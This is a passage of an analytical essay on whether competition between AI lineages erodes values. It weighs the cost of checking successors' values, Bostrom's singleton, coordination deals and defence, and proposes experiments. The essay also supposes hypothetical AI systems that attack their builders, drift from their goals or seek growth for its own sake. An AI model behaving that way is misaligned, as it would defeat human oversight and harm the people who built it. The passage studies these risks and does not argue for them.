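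Checking a successor's values may also bring a competitive benefit, because a successor with different values might attack the agent that built it. If such attacks destroyed more than 5 per cent of the careless lineage's resources in each generation, the careful lineage would grow faster.

### How hard checking would be

Defenders of decoupling expect that checking the values of an AI's successors will become easy. An AI able to design a better successor is already at least as good at AI design as the best human experts, and it can inspect its own workings. Developing a theory of how to align its successors might take a lot of work, but the AI might have to do it only once and could then reuse the theory. Values would become stable within a few generations, which leaves selection little time to act.

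The opposing view is that aligning a successor gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligent AI could probably work out how to align a mind like ours in minutes, but its successor would be another superintelligence, perhaps of a completely new design. For example, a neural network with the goal of making paper clips might try to build a faster version of itself for new hardware. It may be no better than we are at identifying which of its billions of internal numbers give it that goal. Future systems could copy their goals unchanged if they kept them in a separate part, but today's networks don't have one.

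The orthogonality thesis is sometimes used to support decoupling. It holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, a capable competitor could exist for almost any set of values. But it doesn't follow that these competitors are equally likely to arise or last, since some may find it harder to design successors that share their values.

Another argument is that human values change for biological reasons. People die and can't read their children's minds, whereas AI systems could live indefinitely and inspect their copies. One reply is that the governments that censor speech to keep their citizens' values fixed are not the most powerful ones today. This comparison is weak because people have desires of their own that make them resent and flee such governments, and an AI's copies might not have such desires. A stronger reply is that AI systems could alter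 their own minds far more than people can, which would also give them more ways to change their values by accident.

### Whether intelligence displaces blind selection

Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to blind selection, partly because of how much evolution people already direct. People and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, so people partly control the evolution of most mammals by mass. People have also codified laws and languages that once changed without a plan. Boudry and Friederich expect a far greater intelligence to extend this trend, though they call these considerations tentative and speculative.

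The trend is real, but it concerns how much planning goes into each new variant. Even if both lineages in the example planned every successor with perfect foresight, the careful one would still shrink to 0.6 per cent of the total. Neither founder would have chosen that result. Blind selection could therefore disappear from the design of AI systems while impersonal selection among their designers continued.

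Another of Boudry and Friederich's points supports decoupling more strongly. AI developers constantly borrow ideas from each other, which mixes AI lineages and weakens selection between them. If the careful lineage could copy each improvement the careless one discovered, it would not fall so far behind. But it would still have to check how the borrowed design affected its values, which would take time and resources.

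### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what people could lose to competition. In one scenario, minds running as software gradually hand over parts of their thinking to more efficient modules. Each replacement might make economic sense, yet the result could be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. In another, agents that spend time on play, art or friendship lose out to agents that only work. Bostrom suggested that some of these pleasures evolved because they display a person's qualities to others, an advantage they would lose if agents could prove their qualities more easily by other means.

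Competition could be less destructive than this. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they evolved through the same Malthusian competition that produced the rest of complex life. If competition once produced creatures that care about each other, it might do so again.

Whether advanced agents could keep their values under competition would depend on whether they need to care about things for their own sake in order to compete. A commenter on *when does competition lead to recognisable values* argued that an AI with enough strategic ability doesn't need to feel curiosity or enjoy play, because it can work out when exploring or playing would be useful and do it for that reason. The commenter also distinguished cooperation for gain from real friendship, which has to matter for its own sake. Another commenter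 replied that real friendship leads to cooperation too. Both can be right, in which case competition would reward cooperation whether or not it came from friendship.

The argument for decoupling also implies that if agents can copy any useful behaviour without sharing the values behind it, competition is less able to destroy good values but also less able to create them. Even if competition continues, the values of the first AI systems could influence the outcome for a long time. Animals still have traits that their ancestors evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

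### Coordination and its limits

Bostrom thought that steering evolution away from such outcomes would take coordination by a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, as long as it could prevent threats to its own supremacy and solve the largest coordination problems.

A singleton's departments and copies might still compete with each other for resources, and if it suppressed all such competition, it might decay. Settlers travelling at close to the speed of light would also be hard to govern. But an animal's body usually restrains competition among its trillions of cells for decades.

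In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example of such a change. In his model, a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each in principle stop this competitive pressure. He finds it hard to see how anything else could.

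The example of the two lineages shows why defence matters. Suppose the careless lineage grows by 10 per cent per generation. The careful one then grows by 4.5 per cent, and after a hundred generations it has about 82 times its original resources, even though its share of the total is only 0.6 per cent. Those resources could be enough for a good future if nobody can take them away. But the careless lineage is about 170 times as rich, so the careful one survives only if defence takes far fewer resources than attack or its rivals leave it alone.

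Agreements work best when competition hurts everyone. Two AI systems racing to settle distant galaxies might both prefer to go slower and waste less fuel, just as two rival grocers might both prefer to close on Sundays. But an agent that wants growth for its own sake has no reason to accept a slower race. Others would have to stop such an agent from arising or becoming powerful, and the surveillance and force needed to do so could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

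An agreement among people before such agents exist would be easier, though still difficult. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposed deal between the major powers in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said AI companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. The proposal acknowledged that its audience would probably not listen. In terms of the two lineages, such a deal would give developers more time to check each generation and lower the penalty for doing so. It would protect careful developers only as long as it lasted and covered all their serious rivals.

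### What would settle the dispute

It matters how much values change from one generation of AI to the next. Boudry and Friederich compare digital copying with DNA copying, which makes about one error per 100,000 units before proofreading and repair remove most of the errors. They say it isn't clear whether variation in AI will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate redesign. Redesign matters more, because a perfect copy of an old system will eventually lose to a better one. Researchers could have AI systems train their own successors for several generations, then test whether the last one makes the same choices as the first in situations none of them had met before. If values changed very little even without checks, careless agents would keep their values about as well as careful ones.

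If values do change, the next question is whether checking takes fewer resources as AI systems become more capable. Suppose the 5 per cent that the careful lineage loses to checking halved with each generation. Its share of all resources would then stay above 47 per cent however long the contest lasted, and decoupling would be close to complete. If the loss stayed at 5 per cent, that share would shrink towards zero. A few generations of experiments might reveal the trend, though the results may not hold once people can no longer understand the systems.

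If safety checks continue to take a lot of resources, whether advanced agents can keep their values under competition depends on coordination and defence. Rivals would need to detect when someone skips the checks and be able to prevent it. Inspectors could test detection now by trying to tell, from the records a company shares, whether it skipped a safety check. It is harder to study in advance whether a small careful power could defend itself against a much larger careless one, because the answer depends on weapons that nobody has built.
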